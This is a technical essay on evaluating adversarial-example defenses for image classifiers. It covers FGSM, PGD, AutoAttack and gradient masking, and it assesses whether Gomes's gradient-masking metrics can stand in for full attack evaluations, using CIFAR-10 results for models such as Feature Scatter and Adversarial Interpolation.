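# Whether gradient-masking metrics can replace AutoAttack and adaptive attacks in evaluating defenses

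## How robustness is tested and how masked gradients distort the result

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, an attacker might add faint noise to a photograph of a cat so that the model labels it "dog", though a person still sees a cat. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defenses, which are changes to a model or its training meant to remove such inputs or make them rarer. Many of these defenses did well in their inventors' tests but failed when someone else attacked them. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defense makes the model's gradients useless to the attacks its inventors ran but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

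Exposing gradient masking has so far required more demanding attacks, either a standard ensemble called AutoAttack or an attack that an expert designs for the specific defense. Some researchers propose using measurements of the model's gradients instead, which take little computation. Judging that proposal requires knowing how the attacks work and how masking defeats them.

### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

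A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose an input x has the correct label y. The attacker may replace x with any x′ within a distance ε of it, called the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). A common budget is 8/255, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move up or down by up to eight steps. If the classifier returns a class other than y for x′, then x′ is an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still classifies correctly under a given attack.

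Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The budget stays the same regardless of image size, but the shift grows with n. Even a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values.

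Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats a neural network as if it were linear near x. It needs a loss L, a number that is large when the model does badly on the label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by the whole budget at once:

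x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For logistic regression the formula is exact, meaning that no other allowed change increases the loss more. In one such model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a deep network the formula is an approximation, and it is accurate only over the range where the slope of the loss stays roughly constant.

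Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the assumption of a constant slope. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the search starts at x or at a random point near it and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε, and Π returns the point to the allowed region by clipping any pixel that has changed too much. PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. Evaluators typically run tens or hundreds of steps and may restart from several random points.

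Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, a defense in which the model learns from PGD's adversarial examples instead of the clean images. Most later defenses are still compared with it. In the same work, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. But the evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it does not apply to a model whose loss surface has a different shape.

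### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose PGD changes the model's answer on 40 of 100 test images. Anyone can run the model on those 40 adversarial examples to confirm that it isn't robust on those images. The other 60 images may have no adversarial examples within the budget, or PGD may have missed them because it took steps that were too large, ran too few iterations or followed a useless gradient. True robustness, the share of inputs for which no allowed change can flip the model's answer, is therefore at most 60% and could be zero.

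Robust accuracy thus measures a model against a given attack, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that the figure is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Even a long list of failed attacks does not show this, since an attacker needs only one that succeeds.

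Certification is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can make the model misclassify a particular test input. The share of test inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on true robustness.

The two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified lower bound of 93.32%, and their strongest attack left 93.96% of the inputs correctly classified. The true figure lies within that gap of 0.64 percentage points. But such proofs often require a network designed for them, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and most defenses have only the upper bound from the attack.

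### Gradient masking and its causes

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), an early source of the term "gradient masking", also described a way around it. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target. Many of them work because different models tend to fail on the same inputs, and the attack doesn't use the target's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a more geometrical definition, in which a defense masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

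*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily produces.

Some defenses contain a part with no usable derivative. If a preprocessing step rounds pixel values, its output stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere even though the jumps can change the predicted class. Numerical instability can unintentionally have a similar effect. Other defenses randomly vary the input transformation or the network itself on each run, so the gradient from a single run is a poor estimate of the average gradient. The third kind uses very deep computation, for instance by feeding its output back into the network many times. The gradient is multiplied through so many layers that it shrinks toward zero or becomes extremely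 large.

Gradients can also vanish in an ordinary network that is overconfident. In the cross-entropy gradient, the term for the correct class has weight p − 1, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that class, and the term for each other class is weighted by that class's probability. If p equals 1 to within the computer's rounding, every weight is zero and so is the gradient. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original scores, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and 100 iterations of PGD achieved little. They then divided all the scores by a constant, up to 1,000. PGD found far more adversarial examples, although the division changes none of the model's decisions and therefore doesn't affect its robustness. PGD on the original scores had made the model look more robust than it was.

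Sharp curvature of the loss near the data can also mask gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an image classifier that others had trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack similar to FGSM. Such training can succeed by making the model robust, or by making the loss surface so sharply curved around each training image that the single step lands somewhere harmless. They found that the second had happened. In an undefended model, the perturbations from a single-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). In the trained model, the similarity was only 0.02. The gradient had not vanished, since its average size had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction for the attack. Nobody had designed this model to mask gradients, so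 an evaluator cannot rule out masking by reading a defense's description.

An example with one input value shows the mechanism. Let δ be the change to that value and let the budget be 1, so that δ lies between −1 and 1. For the loss, take the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right class; the model errs exactly when this is above zero. Suppose that

L(δ) = −1 + 6δ − 6δ²

At δ = 0 the loss is −1 and the model is correct. The slope there is 6, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1, where the loss would be 5 if it were linear. But the loss rises only until δ = 0.5 and then falls back to −1 at δ = 1, so the model is still correct and FGSM fails. Yet the model is wrong for every δ between about 0.21 and 0.79. PGD with a step size of 0.25 finds an error in one step, since the loss at δ = 0.25 is 0.125.

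A small wrinkle in the surface is enough to defeat PGD as well. Suppose the loss rises slightly to the right of the starting point until δ = 0.02, then falls. To the left, it falls until δ = −0.1, then rises and passes zero at δ = −0.6, where the adversarial region begins. The gradient at δ = 0 points right, so PGD takes small steps in that direction and then oscillates around 0.02, no matter how many iterations it runs. A random starting point would help, since 45% of the allowed range lies to the left of the dip. So would blind guessing, which hits the adversarial region one time in five. Tramèr and colleagues used a random start against the classifier with the crooked surface. They took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, and this attack did significantly better than FGSM with the same total budget.

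### Warning signs

Masking of this kind leaves traces when an evaluator compares attacks with one another. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack is strictly stronger in principle, so it has probably become stuck in a local optimum.
- Black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, succeed more often than attacks with full access to the model. Extra information should never hurt.
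- With an unlimited budget, the attack still does not reach 100% success. An attacker who may change everything can always turn one image into another.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. They suggest 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The classifier with the crooked surface showed the second sign. The single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% with full access to the classifier, but the rate rose to 36.3% when Tramèr and colleagues computed the same kind of perturbation on a different, undefended network and transferred it.

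These signs are still routinely used, and a positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly shifted points. SPSA was the weaker attack on every model type except one, and the paper concludes that only that one masks its gradients. This is weak evidence that the others don't, because SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate and may well do worse than PGD on a masked model too. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note in *Square Attack* that masking also affects black-box attacks that approximate gradients by finite differences, such as SPSA.

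*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that attacks on its defense grow stronger with more iterations, and offers this as evidence against gradient masking. The result shows that the gradient gives the attack a useful direction, but not that it leads to the nearest adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that their five behaviors may not characterize every case, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the items on their own, longer checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient.

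An evaluator can also plot the loss surface. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss over a plane through one image, with one axis pointing toward a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes and local minima, and the paper concludes that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed on it. This method requires a known adversarial example and a person to interpret the plot. Each comparison on the list requires several attack runs and gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) instead treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it.

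### AutoAttack

AutoAttack addresses the same problem by improving the attacks. Croce and Hein observed that evaluations repeatedly failed for mundane reasons, such as a bad step size, a loss that stops giving gradients, or several attacks that share one weakness. They combined four attacks with fixed settings, so the user has nothing to tune. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The ensemble measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for nearly every model they tried, and it is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defenses, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

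APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The search begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. The algorithm reviews the step size at set checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 iterations and the later ones at shorter intervals. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. This removes the need to pick a step size by hand, which strongly affects the result in ordinary PGD, but the cross-entropy gradient still vanishes when the model is overconfident.

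The second component, targeted APGD-DLR, deals with that by changing the loss. Let c be the score of the correct class, t the score of a chosen wrong class, and s₁ to s₄ the four highest scores in descending order. The targeted "difference of logits ratio" is

DLR = −(c − t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2)

Multiplying all of a defense's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels out. The attack runs separately toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting one class at a time gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and two image datasets with more classes.

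FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, then compares its size with the budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes an iterative method that uses the gradients at the current point to approximate the boundary between two classes as a flat surface. Each iteration projects both the current point and the original image onto that surface and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly. Once the point has crossed the real boundary, the algorithm moves it a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues. FAB has no step size. It is also unaffected by the scale of the scores, because it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing a difference in scores by the size of the corresponding difference in gradients. However,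 it still needs informative gradients.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It starts from vertical stripes of maximal perturbation. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position, shifts all pixels in the square up or down to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change only if the margin of the correct class shrinks. The squares get smaller over time. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it to use few queries (single evaluations of the model). AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

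Four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's evaluation show what each component contributes. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs adversarially, and the model of Atzmon and colleagues is overconfident. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual training loss. Xiao and colleagues used "k-winners-take-all" layers, which keep their k largest values and set the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the input changes. The figures are accuracies in percent, at a budget of exactly or almost exactly 8/255.

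| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry (adversarial training) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon (overconfident) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang (changed training loss) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao (k-winners-take-all) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

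On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Square Attack, the only component that doesn't use gradients, found fewer adversarial examples, as expected when gradients are reliable. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack did best and FAB found no adversarial examples. APGD-CE alone would have given Pang's model a robust accuracy of almost 90%, although the model has no robustness at all. Across all models in the main comparison, targeted APGD-DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best component, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

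Even the combined figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts against the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half of what remained under the whole ensemble. They presented AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defenses and said it was not the ultimate attack.

### A fixed ensemble is not an adaptive attack

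An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of a particular defense in order to defeat it. AutoAttack doesn't depend on how the defense works, but discussions of evaluation often confuse the two. The terminology encourages this, since APGD adapts its step size and FAB has "adaptive" in its name. Both adjust only to the progress of their own search, by the same rules for every model. AutoAttack comes closest to an exception with random defenses, for which Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point, left out FAB, and changed Square Attack to score each change by its average effect over 20 runs. The user has to know that the defense is random, but the procedure is otherwise fixed.

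A defense that denoises the image before classifying it, using a step that has no derivative, illustrates the difference. AutoAttack's three gradient-based components get no usable signal through that step, so the evaluation depends on 5,000 queries of Square Attack. An expert who knows about the denoiser can use the fact that its output is close to its input. Athalye and colleagues based backward pass differentiable approximation on this observation. The attacker runs the defense as it is in the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the denoiser had returned the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

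In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) described how they developed adaptive attacks on thirteen defenses. They read each defense's paper and source code and formed hypotheses about why its original evaluation might have missed something. Then they wrote a loss function that gradient descent could optimize, chose a method for optimizing it, and revised both after each failure. For k-winners-take-all, they started from the design, because its inventors had meant the layers to spoil gradients. The resulting attacks were mostly simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

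A metric that could replace AutoAttack would therefore save mostly computing time, because AutoAttack requires almost no effort from its user. Replacing an adaptive attack is harder, because the metric would have to detect, without anyone studying the defense, a weakness that Tramèr and colleagues found only by studying it.

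## The case for measuring gradient masking directly

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a 2022 preprint, Carlos Gomes argued that a metric for gradient masking was worth having and that researchers had hardly looked for one. They had shown that many defenses mask their gradients, but they treated masking as a yes-or-no property. Once they found that a defense masked its gradients, they considered it broken and lost interest in it. Gomes treated masking as a quantity that can be greater in one network than in another.

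Gomes expected the metrics to need less computation than AutoAttack and to put different models on one scale. Gomes also hoped they would spare researchers the work of designing an attack for every new defense. This hope is the most ambitious, because researchers would have to tell from the number whether a defense is robust or the attack on it was too weak.

### The five metrics

Each metric is a number computed for one image and then averaged over many. The simplest is the gradient norm, the length of the loss gradient at the image:

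‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖

Gomes takes a large value as a sign that the loss surface is far from linear and its gradients are uninformative. But in an overconfident network, whose gradients vanish, a small value is the bad sign.

The FGSM-PGD cosine similarity concerns direction. Ideally one would compare the gradient at the image with the direction of the worst point in the allowed region. Nobody knows that point, so Gomes lets PGD stand in for it, with 10 iterations and a step of a quarter of the budget. If u is the change that FGSM makes to the image and v the change that PGD makes, the metric is

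cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the first gradient already pointed to where PGD ended up, and a value near 0 means it gave almost no indication of that endpoint. Tramèr and colleagues had made a similar comparison in passing, and Gomes turned it into a metric and tested it on many more models.

A small example shows what the number means. Take eight pixel values and a budget of 8:

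- FGSM changes them by (+8, −8, +8, +8, −8, +8, −8, −8).
- PGD changes them by (+8, −8, +8, −8, −8, +8, −8, +8).

The signs agree in six places and differ in two. Each agreement adds 64 to u · v and each disagreement subtracts 64, which gives 256. Both vectors have length √512, so the cosine is 256/512 = 0.5. In general, if both attacks change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount and a share q of the signs differ, the cosine equals 1 − 2q. Two unrelated sign patterns differ in about half of the places, so their cosine is about 0.

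FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, except where the pixel is clipped at black or white. PGD can move pixels by less, but *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) cites experiments in which PGD's solutions were mostly at the corners of the allowed region, where every pixel has moved by the full budget. The formula is therefore a fair approximation. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign can still end up moving by less than the full budget, which also affects the cosine.

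PGD collinearity measures how much PGD has to correct its course along the way. With pᵢ for the perturbation at iteration i, out of I iterations, it is the average

(1/(I − 1)) · Σ cos(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁)

Gomes defines pᵢ as the perturbation "returned at" iteration i, and the published scores make sense if this is the individual step. They rule out reading pᵢ as the total change so far, because some networks in the study score 0.04. Even if the second step were perpendicular to the first, the total after two steps would have a cosine of 0.71 with the total after one. If pᵢ is the individual step, the rule for signs applies again, apart from clipping, and a score of 0.04 means that about 48% of the pixels reverse direction from one step to the next.

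Robustness information asks whether the gradient at the image points toward the nearest decision boundary. It relies on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Let x′ be the point DeepFool finds, a the class predicted at x, b the class predicted at x′, and s the scores. Define

g(z) = ∇_z [ s_b(z) − s_a(z) ]

The two scores are equal at the boundary, so g(x′) is perpendicular to it and points into the region of class b. The metric is cos(g(x), g(x′)). It is the closest of the five to the geometric definition of masking in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which also refers to the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

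The linearization error compares the score s of the predicted class at a perturbed image with the value that a straight-line extrapolation from the original image would give:

| s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ − s(x + δ) | / | s(x + δ) |

On the curve −1 + 6δ − 6δ², where FGSM overshoots, the error at δ = 1 is |5 − (−1)| / |−1| = 6. This metric is attractive because it doesn't depend on the success of any attack. Its weakness is that adding the same constant to all of a network's scores changes the denominator, and therefore the metric, without changing the numerator or any of the network's decisions. When the score is near zero, the ratio becomes very large. One network in the study has an average error of 3.4 at a budget of 8/255 and 148.5 at 16/255.

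### The experiment

Gomes computed the metrics for 25 CIFAR-10 models, built mainly on two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28. Three had no defense. The others ranged from simple recipes, such as training on FGSM examples or penalizing large derivatives, to defenses from published papers. Every model also faced FGSM, PGD, the black-box attack SPSA and AutoAttack. Gomes suspected any model that did much better against a single-step attack than against stronger ones, and on this basis identified six as masking their gradients:

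- Two were trained on FGSM examples. One used a budget of 16/255. The other used 8/255 and had suffered "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly learns to resist FGSM and loses its resistance to PGD.
- One was trained at 16/255 on "Step-ll" examples, which come from a single step toward the class that the model considers least likely.
- One used gradient clipping.
- Two were published defenses, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation.

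The table gives the scores on test images, with the cosine and the linearization error at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Gradient norm | FGSM-PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linearization error | Robustness information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine published defenses judged sound | 0.009–0.012 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.09–0.69 | 0.51–0.90 |
| PGD training, 8/255 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
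| Feature Scatter | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.16 |
| Step-ll training, 16/255 | 0.239 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2.65 | 0.54 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.101 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 | 0.14 |
| FGSM training, 8/255, overfitted | 0.397 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| FGSM training, 16/255 | 0.742 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 | 0.79 |
| No defense, ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 0.254 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 5.35 | 0.78 |
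| No defense, ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.34 |
| No defense, WideResNet-28 | 0.206 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 4.03 | 0.45 |

Gomes recommends the FGSM-PGD cosine and PGD collinearity. Both correlate strongly with the drop in accuracy from FGSM to AutoAttack and from FGSM to PGD, and both rank the worst cases in the order that plots of the loss surfaces suggest. Among the 22 defended models, both metrics completely separate the six masked models from the other sixteen. The masked models have cosines of 0.48 or less, while the others have cosines of 0.58 or more. No model's collinearity falls between 0.31 and 0.43.

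The gradient norm does less well, since Feature Scatter has almost the same norm as ordinary PGD training, which nobody suspects of masking. The linearization error separates the groups on test images but not on training images, where Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation have the lowest errors of all 25 models (0.02 and 0.01). Their gradient norms also move from above the range of the sound published defenses on test images to below it on training images. Presumably both networks fit their training images so confidently that the loss surface there is almost flat. The cosine does not reverse in this way, which is a good reason to prefer it. On training images the two defenses score 0.53 and 0.52, still below every defended model judged sound.

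### Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation

The two published defenses are the most interesting cases because their inventors had tested them carefully and the usual attacks had revealed few weaknesses. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduced Feature Scatter, a variant of adversarial training. The method ignores the labels and perturbs a whole batch of images together, instead of perturbing each image separately to raise the loss for its correct label. It compares the network's features for the clean and perturbed batches by matching one set to the other so that the total difference is as small as possible, and it uses that total as the distance between them. It then moves the perturbed images a single step to increase this distance and trains the network on the result.

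On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang's Feature Scatter network classified 90.0% of clean test images correctly, 70.5% after 20 iterations of PGD and 68.6% after 100. A network trained with standard adversarial training scored 44.9% and 44.8% under the same two attacks. PGD with the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy to 60.6%. To check for masking, Zhang and Wang also tested their network on adversarial examples made against an undefended network and against a second copy of their own, and accuracy stayed between about 80% and 89%. They concluded that training had not ended in a degenerate solution.

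The conclusion was too optimistic. When Croce and Hein tested Feature Scatter with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.6% to 36.64%. Adversarial Interpolation, a related method by Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu that perturbs the labels as well as the images during training, fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. Both are below the 44.04% of the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. Most of the drop came from changing the loss function. The automatic version of PGD left Feature Scatter at 64.42% and Adversarial Interpolation at 71.40% with the cross-entropy loss, but at 37.29% and 37.54% with the targeted loss.

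*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. An attacker wants to raise the score of a wrong class and lower the score of the correct one. The gradient of the combined loss is the sum of two gradients, one for each aim. If the gradient for lowering the correct score is much larger and points in a different direction, the attack follows it and neglects the other. Against the Adversarial Interpolation defense, PGD did better when it only raised the highest wrong score.

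Ma and colleagues trace the imbalance largely to label smoothing, which both defenses use. It trains the network toward a target that gives the wrong classes some probability. In their tests, adding label smoothing improved accuracy under PGD but left robustness about the same. The accuracy of an otherwise undefended network rose from 0% to 10.86% under PGD, but their own attack, which pursues the two aims separately before combining them, still reduced it to 0%. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD and went from 44.70% to 44.54% under their attack.

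Gomes's own attacks show the same pattern. Feature Scatter classified 71.5% of test images correctly under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. The first three results would have looked normal to an evaluator, because PGD beat FGSM, while SPSA, a black-box attack, did little better than PGD. But the cosine of 0.48 means, by the sign rule, that FGSM and PGD shift about 26% of the pixels in opposite directions, compared with 11% to 17% for the nine published defenses judged sound. The metric exposed a weakness that PGD and SPSA had missed, which is the best evidence in the study for Gomes's proposal.

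Other simple signs of gradient masking existed, but they were faint or needed a better black-box attack. On Gomes's training images, PGD with an unlimited budget reached the expected 100% success against 23 of the 25 models. It failed on 1.5% of the images for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.5% for Feature Scatter, or perhaps three images and one. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack beat cross-entropy PGD by about five points on both defenses. Chen and Gu's RayS attack uses only the predicted label and searches for the nearest boundary among directions that point to the corners of the allowed region. On 1,000 test images, it reduced accuracy to 44.5% for Feature Scatter and 46.9% for Adversarial Interpolation, about 26 to 28 points lower than PGD with 100 iterations did. However, RayS used up to 40,000 queries per image, so it was no substitute for a quick metric.

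### Undefended models

The last three rows of the table are a problem for the cosine. An undefended ResNet-18 scores 0.064, slightly lower than the worst of the masked models, even though it doesn't mask its gradients. PGD follows those gradients and finds an adversarial example for every image.

One might answer that the undefended network does mask its gradients from single-step attacks, since FGSM fails on it fairly often. On training images, it keeps 44.5% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD. Zhang and Wang found a similar gap in their undefended network, which kept 36.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. On this view, the metric correctly shows that undefended networks mask their gradients a little.

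The answer does not work for the ResNet-18 that Gomes trained for only 20 epochs (passes through the training data). FGSM alone fools it on 93.5% of the training images. Almost no model in the study has gradients more useful to an attacker, yet its cosine is 0.29, well below Feature Scatter's. The effect also appears in the correlation between the cosine and the drop in accuracy from FGSM to AutoAttack. Calculated from the published training-set figures, this correlation is about −0.95 across the 22 defended models and weakens to about −0.80 when the three undefended models are included.

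A likely reason is that the cosine measures how far the loss surface departs from a plane over the whole allowed region. In an undefended network, the nearest adversarial examples lie well within the budget. PGD reaches one quickly, then spends its remaining iterations raising the loss of an image that the network already misclassifies. Its endpoint has little to do with the first gradient, even though that gradient had already led it to an adversarial example. The cosine also falls for every model when the budget doubles to 16/255, and even the PGD-trained network drops from 0.72 to 0.58. A score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with others at the same budget.

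The attack's settings also matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) used a measure close to PGD collinearity, the cosine between the gradients at consecutive PGD steps, and got the opposite result for an undefended model. They trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network samples a label from its own predicted probabilities and is rewarded if the label is correct. Under PGD, a small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy, while an ordinary one kept 5%. The difference was almost entirely due to masking, since the two networks were within 1.3 points of each other under each of AutoAttack's four components, and adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%.

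In this comparison the undefended network scored about 0.8 and the masked one about −0.2, so the measure separated them as hoped. Gomes's undefended ResNet-18, however, had a collinearity of only 0.04. Zou and colleagues used a smaller network and measured the budget by overall (ℓ2) distance. Each of their steps covered about 4% of the budget, compared with 25% for Gomes's. Small steps stay on the same slope for longer, so consecutive gradients agree more. The gradient-norm result is also reversed in this comparison, with the masked network having the smaller gradients both on clean images and during the attack.

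A false alarm on an undefended model often does little harm, because undefended networks are already known not to be robust. A low score for a supposed defense is a reason for suspicion whether the defense masks its gradients or does nothing. The serious error would be a low score for a network that is robust but has an irregular loss surface. No such network appears among the 25, but Gomes concedes that one could exist, since the metrics rest on intuition and experiment rather than theory, and a network far from linear could still be robust. The preprint responds that earlier research has linked robustness to nearly linear behavior around the data, and that the study's own results agree.

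That reply is reasonable, but it shifts the claim from masking to robustness, and the cosine is a poor guide to robustness. A network trained with a strong penalty on large derivatives has a cosine of 0.68 on training images, the same as one of the best published defenses, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 12.5%, compared with 75.5% for the defense. A high cosine can at most indicate that a simple attack will give a trustworthy figure, and the evaluator still has to run that attack.

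Gomes also acknowledges that scores depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a reference score from a network known to be robust. Gomes doesn't consider this a serious problem, because researchers use few architectures and scoring one robust network is quick. That seems right for standard image classifiers. But the two undefended ResNet-18s share an architecture, and one has a cosine more than four times the other's, apparently because one trained for longer. A reference network would therefore also have to match the defense's training, and for a new kind of architecture there may be no network known to be robust.

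### Which attack do the gradients mislead?

An evaluator who hopes to skip AutoAttack wants to know how far PGD overestimates robustness. Gomes instead checked the metrics against the drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD and the drop from FGSM to AutoAttack. Both drops are large whenever FGSM fails, even if PGD works perfectly. The next table uses the accuracies Gomes published for training images, in percent at a budget of 8/255, and adds PGD's overestimate.

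| Model | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack | FGSM-PGD cosine | Robustness information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, 8/255, overfitted | 96.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| FGSM training, 16/255 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Step-ll training, 16/255 | 98.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Gradient clipping | 62.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
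| Adversarial Interpolation | 100.0 | 99.0 | 60.5 | 38.5 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Feature Scatter | 98.5 | 97.5 | 64.0 | 33.5 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| No defense, ResNet-18 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

PGD was accurate to within two points on three of the six masked models, including the two with the lowest cosines, but was wrong by more than 30 points on the two with the highest cosines. The cosine is therefore close to backwards as a measure of how severely masking distorts PGD's results. It can still flag masking, because all six models score below the sound ones. But a researcher who investigated the lowest scores first would start with networks that ten iterations of PGD might well expose, and would reach Feature Scatter last.

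This happens because the cosine measures how closely FGSM's result matches PGD's, treating PGD's as correct. When PGD also fails, the metric compares two failed attacks, and the cosine would be high if the loss led both in the same wrong direction. Feature Scatter's loss surface happens to be irregular enough to keep the cosine moderately low.

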